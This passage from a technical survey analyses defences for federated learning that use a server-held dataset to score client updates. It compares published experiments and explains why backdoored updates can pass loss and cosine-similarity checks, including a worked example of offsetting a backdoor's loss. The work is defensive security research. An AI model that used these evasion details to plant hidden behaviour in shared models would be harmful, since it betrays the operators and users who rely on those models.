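A third of the weight can be enough to control the model, because malicious clients can all send the same update, while honest updates differ and partly cancel out. If any two honest updates have a cosine similarity of 0.1, the average of 80 of them, each as long as the server update, is only a third as long. With two thirds of the weight, the honest clients then contribute a vector 0.22 times as long as the server update, while the malicious clients contribute one 0.33 times as long.

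This also explains why the failures can be sudden. Once the malicious contribution is longer than the honest one, the model starts to move in the attackers' direction, and each round starts from a worse model than the last. On IID MNIST, raising the bias probability from 0.4 to 0.6 increased the error under the attack designed against Krum from 0.07 to 0.89.

Accuracy can also collapse without an attack, as it did on CIFAR-10 at a bias probability of 0.8. One possible cause is that the server trains on a random batch of root examples each round, and some batches contain no examples of the rarer classes. At 0.8, the nine other classes share 20 root examples. On average, a batch of 32, the size used for MNIST, would miss about four of those nine classes, and a batch of 64, the size used for CIFAR-10, would miss about two.

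A larger root dataset with the same skew wouldn't solve this. With 1,000 examples instead of 100, a batch of 32 would still miss about four classes. The server would need a larger batch or would have to sample by class, which works only if the server knows roughly how common each class is among the clients.

### A task with 100 classes

Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, repeated the test on Purchase, a dataset of customer transactions with 100 classes. They used 100 root examples and 20% malicious clients, and averaged accuracy over the last tenth of the training rounds. The attack was untargeted and used no knowledge of the defence. The table gives accuracy as a percentage, and its last column gives the accuracy lost to the attack, in percentage points.

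| Bias probability | No attack | Under attack | Loss due to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.91 | 65.08 | 8.83 |
| 0.3 | 71.52 | 61.57 | 9.95 |
| 0.5 | 68.50 | 58.25 | 10.25 |
| 0.7 | 61.90 | 47.08 | 14.82 |
| 0.9 | 60.22 | 43.11 | 17.11 |

Without an attack, increasing the bias probability from 0.1 to 0.7 reduced FLTrust's accuracy from 73.91% to 61.90%. Mouri and colleagues conclude that FLTrust is highly sensitive to the class distribution of the root dataset.

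The pattern differs from the one in most of the FLTrust experiments. Between 0.1 and 0.9, accuracy without an attack fell by 13.7 points, while the additional damage from the attack grew by only 8.3 points, with no sudden collapse. One reason may be that the attack was not tailored to FLTrust, but neither was the attack designed against Krum, which caused a collapse on IID MNIST.

The root dataset is also unrepresentative even at the lowest bias setting. Mouri and colleagues treat a bias probability of 0.1 as giving every class an equal number of examples, which is true for ten classes but not for 100. With 100 classes, ten examples come from one class and 90 from the other 99. If they drew those 90 at random, about 40 classes would be missing from the root dataset. The 73.91% may therefore already include some loss due to the mismatch.

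At 0.9, the root dataset covers at most 11 of the 100 classes, yet the model still classified 60% of the test examples correctly. It must have learned most classes from the clients' updates alone. It could do so because FLTrust averages only the clients' updates, so the model can learn classes that the server lacks from any client update that has a positive cosine similarity with the server's update.

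The clients in this experiment had IID data, so every honest client held the same mix of classes, and their scores probably fell together. If only a few clients had held the missing classes, the server might have ignored those clients, as it did the client in the two-parameter example.

### Loss scores and a balanced validation set

The server can also use its data to measure loss instead of running a direction test. *VARS-FL* (Lakas and Ferrag, 2026), which uses validation loss to choose which clients take part in training, seems to have tolerated one kind of mismatch well. The method isn't a defence, and the experiments had no malicious clients.

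In each round, ten of 100 clients train the model. The server then does the following:

1. It measures the loss of the previous shared model on its validation dataset, and then the loss of each client's model.
2. It gives each client a quality score, which is the fall in loss, or zero if the loss rose, divided by the largest fall in the round. A small minimum prevents a score of exactly zero.
3. It averages each client's last five scores and multiplies the result by $\ln(1 + p)$, where $p$ is the number of rounds in which the client has taken part.
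4. It picks the clients with the highest results for 70% of the places in the next round and fills the rest at random. In the first 15 rounds, it picks all clients at random.

The scores affect only who takes part. The server combines the updates with ordinary FedAvg.

The task was to sort network traffic from connected devices into normal traffic and 14 kinds of intrusion. The clients' data were strongly non-IID, with each client holding between one and all 15 classes. Lakas and Ferrag compared two validation datasets. One had 110,407 examples in the same class proportions as the test data, so 18% were normal traffic and about 0.1% were the rarest intrusion. The other had 2,250 examples, 150 from each class. The table gives results on the same test data after 100 rounds, averaged over three runs. Macro F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score and gives every class equal weight.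 Precision is the share of the model's predictions of a class that are correct.

| Measure | Random selection | Proportional set | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 76.71 | 81.85 | 81.61 |
| Macro F1 (%) | 55.65 | 64.22 | 63.74 |
| Precision (%) | 72.81 | 80.26 | 73.91 |
| Loss | 0.585 | 0.494 | 0.489 |

The balanced set worked about as well as the proportional one by most measures, and scoring took about a fiftieth of the computation. But precision fell by 6.35 points, which removed almost all of its advantage over random selection, although according to the paper's text all the measures changed by less than one point. Precision varied by about four points across the three runs, so some of the drop may be due to chance.

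Lakas and Ferrag attribute the result to each score being a difference between two losses on the same examples. Any bias in the validation dataset affects both losses and, they argue, largely cancels out. This is true of some biases. For example, 100 hard examples that no update improves add the same amount to the loss before and after an update.

Class shares don't cancel in the same way. Suppose a task has $M$ equally common classes and the validation dataset draws a fraction $b$ of its examples from class 1. Let $\Delta_1$ be the fall in loss on class 1 due to an update and $\bar\Delta$ the average fall on the other classes. The skew then changes the measured fall in loss by

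$$\left(b - \frac{1}{M}\right)(\Delta_1 - \bar\Delta)$$

The error is zero if the update improves all classes equally, and large if the update improves class 1 at the expense of the others. Clients with non-IID data often send updates that help some classes more than others.

A different mix of classes can reverse the ranking of clients. Suppose client A lowers the loss on a common class by 0.10 and doesn't affect a rare one, while client B lowers the loss on the common class by 0.02 and on the rare class by 0.50. If the common class makes up 95% of the validation dataset, A's score is 0.095 and B's is 0.044. If the two classes have equal shares, A's score is 0.05 and B's is 0.26.

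The selection method makes such reversals less harmful by averaging scores over several rounds, filling 30% of the places at random and not using the scores as weights. The skew was also milder than in the FLTrust experiments. Rare classes had far more weight in the balanced set than in the proportional one, but no class made up more than 18% of either.

### Why a loss score may tolerate more skew than a direction test

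For a very small step, the fall in loss is roughly proportional to the dot product of the update and the server's gradient, as the derivation of Zeno++ showed. Because this dot product is also the numerator of the cosine similarity, an update that slightly lowers the server's loss also has a positive cosine similarity, whatever the skew. So neither score has an advantage if only the sign is used.

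The difference arises because cosine similarity divides by the length of the whole update, including the parts that have no effect on the server's examples. Suppose again that the root dataset lacks a class, that its loss depends only on the first parameter and that the server update is (2, 0). A client that sends (2, 0) and one that sends (2, 3) lower the server's loss by the same amount, so they get the same loss score. But the second client's cosine similarity is 0.55, compared with 1 for the first, even if its extra 3 helps the missing class. FLTrust would also shorten the second client's update from a length of 3.6 to 2.

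A loss score is probably also less noisy than the direction of the server update. The score is one number averaged over the whole validation dataset, while the direction involves thousands or millions of parameters and, in FLTrust, comes from one small batch. The balanced set in the network experiment also had more than 20 times as many examples as FLTrust's root dataset, which would further reduce the noise in the scores.

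But this tolerance doesn't protect the missing class. An update of (2, −3) lowers the server's loss just as much as (2, 3), so a malicious client can damage that class without affecting its own loss score. An honest client's update of (−0.5, 3) raises the server's loss, so loss-based methods that reject updates that raise the loss would ignore it too. Lakas and Ferrag warn that the validation dataset must cover all the classes, because the scores may undervalue clients with classes that it lacks.

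FedGreed failed with strongly skewed clients, so balanced validation data aren't always enough, although FedGreed scored updates by their absolute loss rather than by improvement. A direct comparison of the two kinds of score would need the same skewed server data, clients and attacks, but the network experiment had no attackers.

### What the proofs assume about the server's data

The theorems for Zeno, Zeno++ and FLTrust each make a different assumption about how the server's data relate to the clients'.

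| Method | Assumption | Effect of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Zeno | On average, the loss on the server's sample equals the loss on all the training data | The theorem no longer applies |
| Zeno++ | The server's gradient is, on average, within a limited distance of the true one | The permanent error grows |
| FLTrust | The root dataset and every client's data come from the same distribution | The theorem no longer applies |

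Zeno's assumption is stricter than ranking the updates requires. A constant difference between the two losses would cancel out of every score, so only differences that vary between models can affect the ranking. Skewed class proportions usually cause such differences, because updates improve some classes more than others.

Xie and colleagues make a more flexible assumption for Zeno++, because a larger mismatch only requires a larger $V_3$ in the error bound. They prove a similar bound for losses that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which are flat only where they are lowest. In that bound, $V_3$ limits how close the model's loss is guaranteed to get to the lowest possible loss.

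In a task with $M$ equally common classes, a bias probability of $b$ shifts the server's average gradient by

$$\left(b - \frac{1}{M}\right)(\nabla L_1 - \nabla \bar L)$$

where $\nabla L_1$ is the gradient on class 1 and $\nabla \bar L$ is the average gradient on the other classes. With ten classes, the shift is 0.3 times the difference between the two gradients at $b = 0.4$ and 0.5 times at $b = 0.6$.

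No mismatch can violate this assumption, because the theorem also assumes that neither gradient has a squared length above $V_1$. The squared distance between them therefore can't exceed $4V_1$, even if the server's data have nothing to do with the task. The theorem still holds in that case, but its guarantee is not useful.

FLTrust makes the strictest assumption, since it rules out differences between the clients as well as between the clients and the server. Its theorem has a term for the size of the root dataset but none for a mismatch between that dataset and the clients' data. However, one inequality in the proof, given in the section on FLTrust, holds for any root dataset and shows where such a term would appear. If skewed root data shift the server's gradient by a distance $B$, the inequality's bound on the error in the combined update grows by up to $3B$.

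Both bounds would loosen gradually as the skew increased. Neither proof predicts a threshold like the one on IID MNIST, where the defence worked at a bias probability of 0.4 but was useless at 0.6.

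## Adjusting the scores for clients with unlike data

A server often can't fix a mismatch by collecting better data, so several defences change the reference or the scoring rule to let honest clients with unusual data keep some influence.

### A reference for each client

Prakash, Hashemi and colleagues (2020), in *Secure and Fault Tolerant Decentralized Learning*, compare each client only with itself. Before training, their method, DiverseFL, asks every client for a small sample of its data with the same mix of labels as the whole. The server keeps the samples in a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor that even the server's administrator can't read. Each round then works as follows:

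1. The enclave trains a copy of the current model on each client's sample, for as many steps as the client takes. This gives the client's guiding update.
2. It accepts the client's real update if the two have a positive dot product and the real one is between half and twice as long as the guiding one.
3. It averages the accepted updates with equal weights.

A client that holds only pictures of cats therefore has to agree with an update computed from pictures of cats.

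Prakash and colleagues tested this with 23 clients. They sorted the training data by class before dividing it, so each client held only a few of the classes. Five clients were faulty and sent noise, constant values, reversed updates or updates trained on flipped labels. In the flipped-label test on MNIST, the honest clients' updates agreed in direction with their guiding updates in all 1,000 rounds. For each of three faulty clients that they tracked, the updates agreed in at most three rounds.

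On CIFAR-10 with five noisy clients, DiverseFL reached 80.8% accuracy, compared with 81.0% for a server that knew which clients were faulty. With 17 faulty clients, both reached only 28.5%, because the six healthy clients held about a quarter of the sorted data and filtering can't supply the classes they lacked. Even with a random 1% of the training data as its root dataset, FLTrust did worse than DiverseFL in these tests, because a balanced sample doesn't resemble any single client's data.

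DiverseFL relies on clients to supply clean samples. Prakash and colleagues assume that clients are honest but may malfunction, as accredited hospitals with unreliable computers might. A malicious client could mislabel its sample in the same way as its training data, and its guiding update would then resemble its poisoned updates. The method is therefore a defence against faults, and Prakash and colleagues did not test it against attackers. Clients must also let some real data leave their devices, which federated learning is meant to avoid, and trust the enclave to protect it. The processing load is modest. One enclave with 128 MB of memory could serve at least 119 clients if each shared 1% of its data, and at least 38 if each shared 3%.

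### A reference for each group of similar clients

*FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) has clients with similar data share a reference. It places intermediate computers, called fog nodes, between the clients and the central server. There might be one node per US state, on the theory that people in Wisconsin write more like each other than like people in Alabama. Each node has its own root dataset and uses FLTrust to combine its clients' updates. The central server then averages the nodes' updates without scoring them. It can also use a method such as SCAFFOLD, which corrects for drift between groups with different data.

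Rassou and Gonzalez largely copied the FLTrust experiments, with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and $q = 0.5$. They grouped clients by over-represented class, ten to a group, and gave each node 100 root examples with the same skew. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | FLTrust | FoggyTrust, plain average | FoggyTrust, SCAFFOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.34 | 53.96 | 55.01 |
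| Flipped labels | 52.81 | 50.01 | 51.43 |
| Designed against Krum | 32.13 | 48.37 | 49.18 |
| Designed against trimmed mean | 32.57 | 51.65 | 52.30 |
| Backdoor | 50.36 | 52.11 | 55.59 |

FoggyTrust gained 16 to 20 points under the attacks designed against Krum and the trimmed mean, and lost one to three points under flipped labels. Rassou and Gonzalez attribute the loss to the small groups, because a few malicious clients with high scores have more influence among ten clients than among 100. The backdoor also succeeded on 3.71% of the chosen inputs with the plain-average version, compared with 0.60% with FLTrust. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the accuracies of FLTrust and this version never differed by more than 3.4 points, and each was more accurate in some tests.

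FoggyTrust's large gains on CIFAR-10 are over a weak FLTrust baseline. Rassou and Gonzalez could not reproduce the accuracy of 80% or more that Cao and colleagues reported for FLTrust, and suspect the original experiments used an undisclosed starting model or an extra processing step. FoggyTrust may therefore fix a weakness that a better-trained FLTrust model doesn't have.

FoggyTrust also had ten times as much root data as FLTrust. When Rassou and Gonzalez divided 100 examples among the ten nodes, accuracy on MNIST without an attack fell from 96.27% to 78.82%, while FLTrust reached 95.22% with the same 100 examples. So the operator has to collect and check a full root dataset for every group. It also has to know which clients are alike. The experimenters could sort clients by their most common class, but a real operator would have to guess from something visible, such as location.

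Location was an imperfect guide in their test on real data, which used photographs from automatic cameras in three African wildlife areas, with ten clients per area. The attack on the trimmed mean reduced FLTrust's accuracy from 63.83% to 42.97% and FoggyTrust's from 64.55% to 60.29%. Plain FedAvg did better than both, with and without attacks. Rassou and Gonzalez point out that weather, lighting and camera position vary a great deal within one area. They trained for only 200 rounds, so the results may be weak evidence about a finished model.

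Grouping can also give malicious clients more influence when they act together. In the earlier FLTrust example, 80 honest clients scored 0.4 and 20 malicious ones scored 0.05, which gave the malicious clients 3% of the weight. If the same 20 clients filled two of ten groups, those two nodes would have no honest updates to average. The malicious clients' scores would still be low, but the scores only set relative weights within each group, so the two nodes would supply a fifth of the final average.

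### Bending updates towards the server's

FLTrust gives an update no weight if it points even slightly away from the server update. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, keep every update but turn it towards the server update first. Their method, BR-DRAG, replaces each client update $g_i$ with

$$v_i = (1-\lambda_i)\,\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i + \lambda_i\, g_0, \qquad \lambda_i = c\,\bigl(1 - \cos(g_i, g_0)\bigr)$$

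where $g_0$ is the server update and $c$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. The server averages the results with equal weights. An update that agrees perfectly with the server's has $\lambda_i = 0$ and stays as it is, apart from its length. The more an update disagrees, the more of it the server replaces with its own.

The three clients from the section on mismatched data show the effect. The root dataset lacks a class that depends on the second parameter, and the server update is (2, 0). The value of $c$ is 0.5, as in the experiments by Xiao and colleagues.

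| Client | Update | $\lambda_i$ | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, common classes | (2, 0.5) | 0.01 | (1.94, 0.48) |
| Honest, missing class | (−0.5, 3) | 0.58 | (1.03, 0.82) |
| Malicious | (1, −3) | 0.34 | (1.10, −1.25) |

The average is (1.36, 0.02), so the model improves very slightly on the missing class, whereas FLTrust's combined update of (1.62, −0.10) made the model worse on that class. The specialist client's update now contributes to the average, but the malicious client's update almost cancels it out.

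BR-DRAG also mixes the server's own update into the clients' updates. At $c = 0.5$, an update at right angles to the server's becomes half server update, and an exactly reversed one becomes the server update itself. Reversing an update is therefore a poor attack against BR-DRAG, since the closer the update is to an exact reversal, the closer the result is to ordinary training on the root dataset. Cao and colleagues had kept the server update out of FLTrust's average because 100 examples are too few to learn much from. Xiao and colleagues used 3,000 root examples for BR-DRAG, more than twice as many as the average client held on CIFAR-10. They did not compare BR-DRAG with a model trained on those examples alone, so it is hard to tell how much the clients contributed when most of them were malicious.

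In the BR-DRAG experiments, the server selected ten of 40 clients per round. When 30% of clients reversed their updates on CIFAR-10, BR-DRAG's accuracy was 13.4 points higher than FLTrust's in one test and 9.8 points higher in another with a different degree of skew. BR-DRAG also kept learning when 60% of clients were malicious. Removing all examples of three classes from its root dataset lowered its accuracy, but it was still more accurate than FLTrust was with a complete one.

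However, these comparisons did not use FLTrust's actual rule, so BR-DRAG's lead over FLTrust itself remains unmeasured. In Xiao and colleagues' formula for FLTrust, the server's direction replaces the direction of every accepted client update, so the clients can add almost nothing to what the model learns from the server's data. In a separate test, the researchers kept the clients' directions but did not divide by the sum of the trust scores. If every client scored 0.1, that version would move the model a tenth as far as FLTrust.

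### BR-DRAG's convergence claim

Xiao and colleagues prove a bound on the average squared slope of the loss that holds for any proportion of malicious clients and applies to neural networks. They assume that the ratio of each honest update's length to the server update's length stays within fixed limits, and that honest clients agree with the server on average. They state that the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, as it would without attackers.

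The published bound supports this rate only in a special case. Let $w$ be the share of malicious clients in a round, and let $x$ be the sum of their cosine similarities with the server update, divided by the number of selected clients. With all the constants written out, the bound contains the term

$$\frac{\sigma_L^2}{\chi}\cdot\frac{|w(1-c) + cx|}{c\,U\,(w-x)}$$

where $\sigma_L^2$ limits the noise in clients' gradients, $U$ is the number of local training steps and $\chi$ is a positive constant. The step size has cancelled out of this term, so smaller steps don't reduce it and more rounds don't either.

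The term is zero only if $c = w/(w-x)$. Setting $c$ this way would require knowing, in every round, how many clients were malicious and how far their updates pointed from the server's. Since $c$ can't exceed 1, the malicious updates would also have to point away from the server's on average, so the error remains if they agree even slightly with it. At the fixed value of 0.5 that Xiao and colleagues used, the condition holds only if every malicious update is the exact reverse of the server update.

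The theorem also treats the server's training steps as steps on the clients' combined loss, so it has no term for the problem BR-DRAG is supposed to ease, a root dataset that differs from the clients' data.

HadAGG, the method in *Malicious or Benign?*, also corrects suspect updates by projection instead of discarding them. It first tries to separate honest outliers from attackers, using cosine similarity and Shapley values, which measure how much each client contributes to the combined result.

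### Checking the server's reference against the clients

Two other methods weight clients, as FLTrust does, but base part of the weight on comparisons between clients. *FLTG* (Wen, Ai and colleagues, 2025) first drops every update whose cosine similarity with the server update isn't positive. Among the rest, the server picks the client whose update differs most in direction from the previous round's global model. It gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble that client's, rescales all the remaining updates to the server update's length and averages them.

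Once a client passes the first filter, its weight under FLTG no longer depends on how strongly it agrees with the server. An honest client that scored 0.02 because the root dataset is skewed can recover its influence, and so can a malicious client with the same score. The filter is unchanged, so the specialist client in the example, whose cosine similarity was −0.16, still has no influence. Wen and colleagues claim that FLTG works when more than half of the clients are malicious, based on tests with MNIST and CIFAR-10 against five attacks they describe as classic.

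According to Xiao and colleagues' summary, FLEST blends FLTrust's score with an anomaly score based on clustering the updates, and adjusts the mixture from round to round. A server with a skewed root dataset could then rely more on what the clients have in common. But the anomaly score is useful only if honest clients form the largest group, so the more FLEST relies on it, the more it gives up the main advantage of server data.

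### Judging a client against the rest of the round

Honest clients with unusual data often fail a test that rejects every update that raises the server's loss. Shrestha and Joshi (2026), in *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, compare each client with the others in the same round instead. The server applies each update alone and measures the change in accuracy, $a_i$, on 1,000 validation images. It then computes

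$$z_i = \frac{a_i - \text{median}(a)}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the changes from their own median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation for bell-shaped data. The server rejects a client if $z_i$ is below −3.5.

Suppose eight honest clients change the accuracy by 0, −1, −2, −3, −3, −4, −5 and −8 percentage points, and two malicious clients change it by −30 and −35. A fixed threshold of zero would reject seven of the eight honest clients. The median of all ten changes is −3.5 and the MAD is 2, so the new rule rejects only updates that lower accuracy by more than 13.9 points. It therefore keeps all eight honest clients and rejects both malicious ones.

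The server also compares each update with the parameter-by-parameter median of all the updates. An update of typical length passes only if its cosine similarity with this median is at least 0.1, and the server rejects any update more than about 2.1 times the typical length. It then combines the accepted updates in a trimmed mean, giving more weight to clients whose past updates also did well.

Both tests assume that the clients scoring near the middle of each round are honest. Shrestha and Joshi had ten malicious clients among 50 and selected ten clients per round, so malicious clients would make up at least half of those selected in about one round in 55.

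They tested the method on MNIST with malicious clients that trained on flipped labels. They divided each class's examples among the clients in random proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ controls the skew. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the clients' class mixes differ moderately, and at $\alpha = 0.1$ a few clients hold most of each class. The table gives percentages averaged over five runs of 100 rounds.

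| Measure | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, FedAvg | 72.82 | 79.63 |
| Accuracy, trimmed mean | 77.47 | 89.40 |
| Accuracy, weighting without screening | 98.41 | 96.43 |
| Accuracy, weighting with screening | 98.37 | 95.25 |
| Honest updates kept by screening | 90.30 | 76.90 |
| Malicious updates accepted by screening | 4.18 | 11.45 |

As the clients' data became less alike, with $\alpha$ falling from 0.5 to 0.1, the share of honest updates that the screening rejected rose from a tenth to almost a quarter. It also accepted nearly three times as many malicious updates, which rose from about 1% to 4% of all accepted updates. Moving the threshold could reduce one kind of mistake only by increasing the other. Shrestha and Joshi did not test other thresholds or report which honest clients had their updates rejected, although those with the rarest data seem the most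 likely.

Weighting alone, which accepted every malicious update, was 1.2 points more accurate than screening at $\alpha = 0.1$. It gave malicious clients so little weight that excluding them brought no benefit, whereas screening lost accuracy by rejecting honest updates. If accuracy is the only goal, the server may therefore do better without screening. Shrestha and Joshi argue that rejecting updates outright matters when acceptance has other consequences, such as payment for taking part.

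### What the looser rules let in

A change that admits an unusual honest client can also admit an attacker. Under peer-relative screening, the limit on how much harm an update may do depends on how much the clients differ. If the MAD in the example doubled to 4 because the honest clients held more varied data, the server would accept updates that do up to 24.3 points of harm. Attackers can also raise the limit. The two malicious clients in the example raised it from 10.8 points to 13.9.

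For BR-DRAG, the effect depends on how closely malicious updates align with the server's. Suppose again that the updates from 80 honest clients each have a cosine similarity of 0.4 with the server update, and 20 malicious clients all send the same update. The table shows how far the malicious clients can push the model at right angles to the server update, as a share of the server update's length.

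| Malicious clients' cosine similarity | FLTrust | BR-DRAG, $c = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

BR-DRAG weights all clients equally, so it gives more influence than FLTrust does to attackers that know little about the server's data and whose updates agree only weakly with the server's. It is stricter than FLTrust against attackers that can predict the server update well, because it limits the part of each client update perpendicular to the server update to 0.65 times the server update's length. FLTrust has no such limit and gives these attackers high scores.

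How much this matters in practice is unknown because the experiments did not include attackers that exploit the new rules. Rassou and Gonzalez reused four attacks from the FLTrust experiments but left out the one designed against FLTrust. Xiao and colleagues call two of their attacks adaptive, but these attacks keep malicious updates close to honest ones to fool defences that measure distances between clients, and BR-DRAG doesn't measure those distances. Shrestha and Joshi used only label flipping and say that adaptive and cooperating attackers need separate study. In FLTG's threat model, the attacker can know the aggregation rule, but this makes a test harder only if the attack uses that knowledge. The teams that proposed these methods also produced all the results for them.

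Studies of other defences suggest that attackers can exploit differences between clients. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) includes an attack designed to do this. On MNIST with non-IID clients, the attack severely degraded two defences in which each client smooths its own updates over time, although one of them had beaten the paper's own method when attackers sent reversed updates. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) uses the differences between clients to measure what an attacker can do, and introduces an attack, Trapsetter, that reduced test accuracy by a further 8% to 10% compared with other leading attacks.

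## Why backdoored updates can score well

Adjusting a score for unusual clients changes how much disagreement the server tolerates, but not what the score measures. Every score described so far depends on clean examples, using either the loss or error on them or a server update computed from them. A backdoored model behaves normally on clean examples, so these scores show little sign of the backdoor.

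In practice, a backdoor often lowers accuracy slightly, but the drop can be too small for a server to notice. In the doodle experiment by Perifanis and Pavlidis, three malicious clients backdoored a model trained with plain averaging, and it still classified 97.34% of ordinary doodles correctly, compared with 97.64% without an attack. On 100 validation examples, that difference averages 0.3 extra mistakes. Even when all ten clients were malicious, accuracy fell by 0.80 points, or less than one extra mistake per 100 examples.

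### A hidden change in a two-parameter model

Suppose a model has two parameters, both at 0. The first controls ordinary learning, and the second controls a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs chosen by the attacker. The loss on clean data is $\frac{1}{2}(x_1 - 2)^2$, which depends only on the first parameter, and the server update is (2, 0). The table gives the scores of three clients, using the penalty weight of 0.05 from the Zeno example.

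| Client | Update | Clean loss after the update | Descent score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, ordinary data | (1.6, 0) | 0.08 | 1.792 | 1.0 |
| Honest, unusual data | (1.6, −1.2) | 0.08 | 1.720 | 0.8 |
| Malicious | (1.6, 1.2) | 0.08 | 1.720 | 0.8 |

All three updates lower the clean loss from 2 to 0.08. Zeno's length penalty lowers the scores of the malicious client and the honest client with unusual data by the same amount, 0.072. FLTrust gives both a trust score of 0.8, because cosine similarity measures how far an update departs from the server update, regardless of the effect of that departure. Zeno++ would accept all three, since its threshold in the published experiments never exceeded 0.02.

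ERR and LFR compare the combined model with and without each client. Under plain averaging, the first parameter ends at 1.6 whichever client the server leaves out, so every client has an impact of zero and the server has to choose at random whom to remove. Fang and colleagues adapted these two defences to stop attackers who want a high error rate on all inputs, not to catch backdoors.

FLTrust restricts the attacker. An update of (0, 2), which changes only the hidden behaviour, would get a trust score of zero, so a malicious client must also contribute to ordinary learning to have any influence. Rescaling then limits how much one update can change the hidden behaviour. But small changes can build up. With nine ordinary honest clients and one malicious client, the combined update would be (1.97, 0.10). The hidden parameter moves a twentieth as far as the ordinary one, and it keeps moving in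 later rounds unless an honest client pushes it back.

Perifanis and Pavlidis observed this kind of slow growth under FLTrust, where the backdoor's success rate was still rising after 50 rounds. They say the malicious clients received positive trust scores because 80% of those clients' training data were clean, so their updates agreed with the server's in most directions.

### Rare inputs and small validation datasets

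A server would catch a backdoor if its data included the attacker's chosen inputs with correct labels. If those inputs make up 0.1% of real data, a random sample of $n$ examples contains at least one of them with probability $1 - 0.999^n$.

| Validation examples | Chance of at least one targeted input | Rise in error from one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.001 |
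| 3,000 | 95% | 0.0003 |

A server with 100 examples would therefore have no targeted inputs about nine times out of ten. If it had one, a fully working backdoor would raise the error rate by only 0.01, as much as any other single mistake. A larger dataset is more likely to include a targeted input, but the average rise in the error rate is 0.001 at any size.

Loss is a finer measure, but a client can offset the rise that a backdoor causes. If the backdoor cuts the probability of the correct answer on the one targeted example from 0.9 to 0.1, the loss on that example rises by 2.2. The update can cancel this rise in the total loss by also raising the probability of the correct answer on each of the other 99 examples from 0.60 to just over 0.61.

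The calculation applies to backdoors that respond to natural inputs, such as cars of a certain colour. If the backdoor responds to an artificial mark that the attacker adds, a random sample of natural data will contain no examples of the mark, however large the sample.

### What FLTrust's low success rates cover

Scores based on clean data can help against backdoors. Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets with 20% of clients malicious in every round, and the backdoor success rate was at most 0.03 on all of them. Training lasted 1,000 to 2,500 rounds, which gave a slow backdoor plenty of time to build up, so the result is evidence that FLTrust can stop one.

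However, the attack in that test relied on greatly enlarged updates. Under plain averaging, honest updates dilute a backdoor carried by updates of normal size, and enlarging the malicious updates overcomes the dilution. FLTrust's rescaling removes that advantage. The test therefore shows that FLTrust defeats backdoors that depend on enlarged updates, but it provides much less evidence about backdoors that work with updates of normal size.

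The attack that Cao and colleagues designed against FLTrust itself was untargeted, so they did not test a backdoor adapted to the defence.

Two results from earlier sections are consistent with this. Sageflow slowed but did not stop a backdoor attack that didn't enlarge its updates, and when Gao and colleagues retested Zeno++ and AFLGuard, neither stopped the backdoor.

### Backdoors that pass accuracy checks

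Early work on federated backdoors showed that ordinary accuracy reveals little about them. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* reports that, in a word-prediction task with 80,000 clients, eight malicious clients were enough to reach 50% accuracy on the backdoor task, while corrupting only the training data took 400. A single client also planted ten backdoors at once, and main-task accuracy fell by less than 1%. The paper concludes that the usual measures of quality cover how well a model learned its main task, "but not what else it has learned".

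The same paper reports that its backdoored models evaded detectors that measured accuracy on the main task and detectors that measured cosine similarity between a client's model and the shared model. The second kind is weaker than FLTrust's test, which compares the small differences between the models. Those differences can point in a harmful direction even when the models are nearly identical. The result is therefore direct evidence against accuracy checks but only indirect evidence against FLTrust.

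Related backdoor attacks differ greatly in strength. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* reports that in an attack by Bhagoji and colleagues, the attacker had to take part in every round to keep the backdoor working, and the backdoor changed the answer for only one image. The paper, which comes from a rival team, also reports that the attack failed to converge on large networks.

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, studied backdoors on rare inputs, which they call edge cases. In one test, the backdoored model classified photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. CIFAR-10 contains no such photographs, so a validation dataset of any size drawn from it would have missed this backdoor. They planted such backdoors in five tasks, covering images, handwriting and text, when 0.5% to 1% of clients were malicious.

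They tested five defences on three of these tasks: a limit on update length, Krum, Multi-Krum, a rule based on the geometric median, and a small amount of added noise. Attackers who controlled their updates directly got past all five. Attackers who only corrupted their training data got past the length limit and the geometric median, but on CIFAR-10 Krum and Multi-Krum usually stopped them. None of the five defences uses server data. We don't yet know how well a server with clean data would do against the same backdoors, but the sampling calculation gives little reason for optimism.

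Published attack success rates can also be too high. In *BackFed*, a benchmark for federated backdoors, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) corrected a coding error in one published attack, and its effectiveness fell significantly. Like other critics of server-held data, they assume in their tests that the server has none.

### FLTrust against backdoors in intrusion detection

In *When Does Trust Help?*, Tusar and Sazid (2026) tested FLTrust with ten clients training a model to classify network traffic. The malicious clients, usually two of the ten, planted a backdoor that made the model label marked attack traffic as harmless. They also reversed their updates to damage the model's accuracy. The server held at least 1,024 clean examples, which did not overlap with the clients' data.

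Tusar and Sazid compared FLTrust with RepGuard, their own method. RepGuard scores each client's model on the root dataset by its accuracy and by how closely its outputs and internal representations match those of a model the server trains. When two of the ten clients are malicious, it keeps the six highest-scoring clients and mixes the server's own update into the average. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over six runs. The trigger is the mark that activates the backdoor, and its strength is how much it alters the input.

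| Test | FedAvg | FLTrust | RepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak trigger | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Moderate trigger, one malicious client | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Moderate trigger, two malicious clients | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
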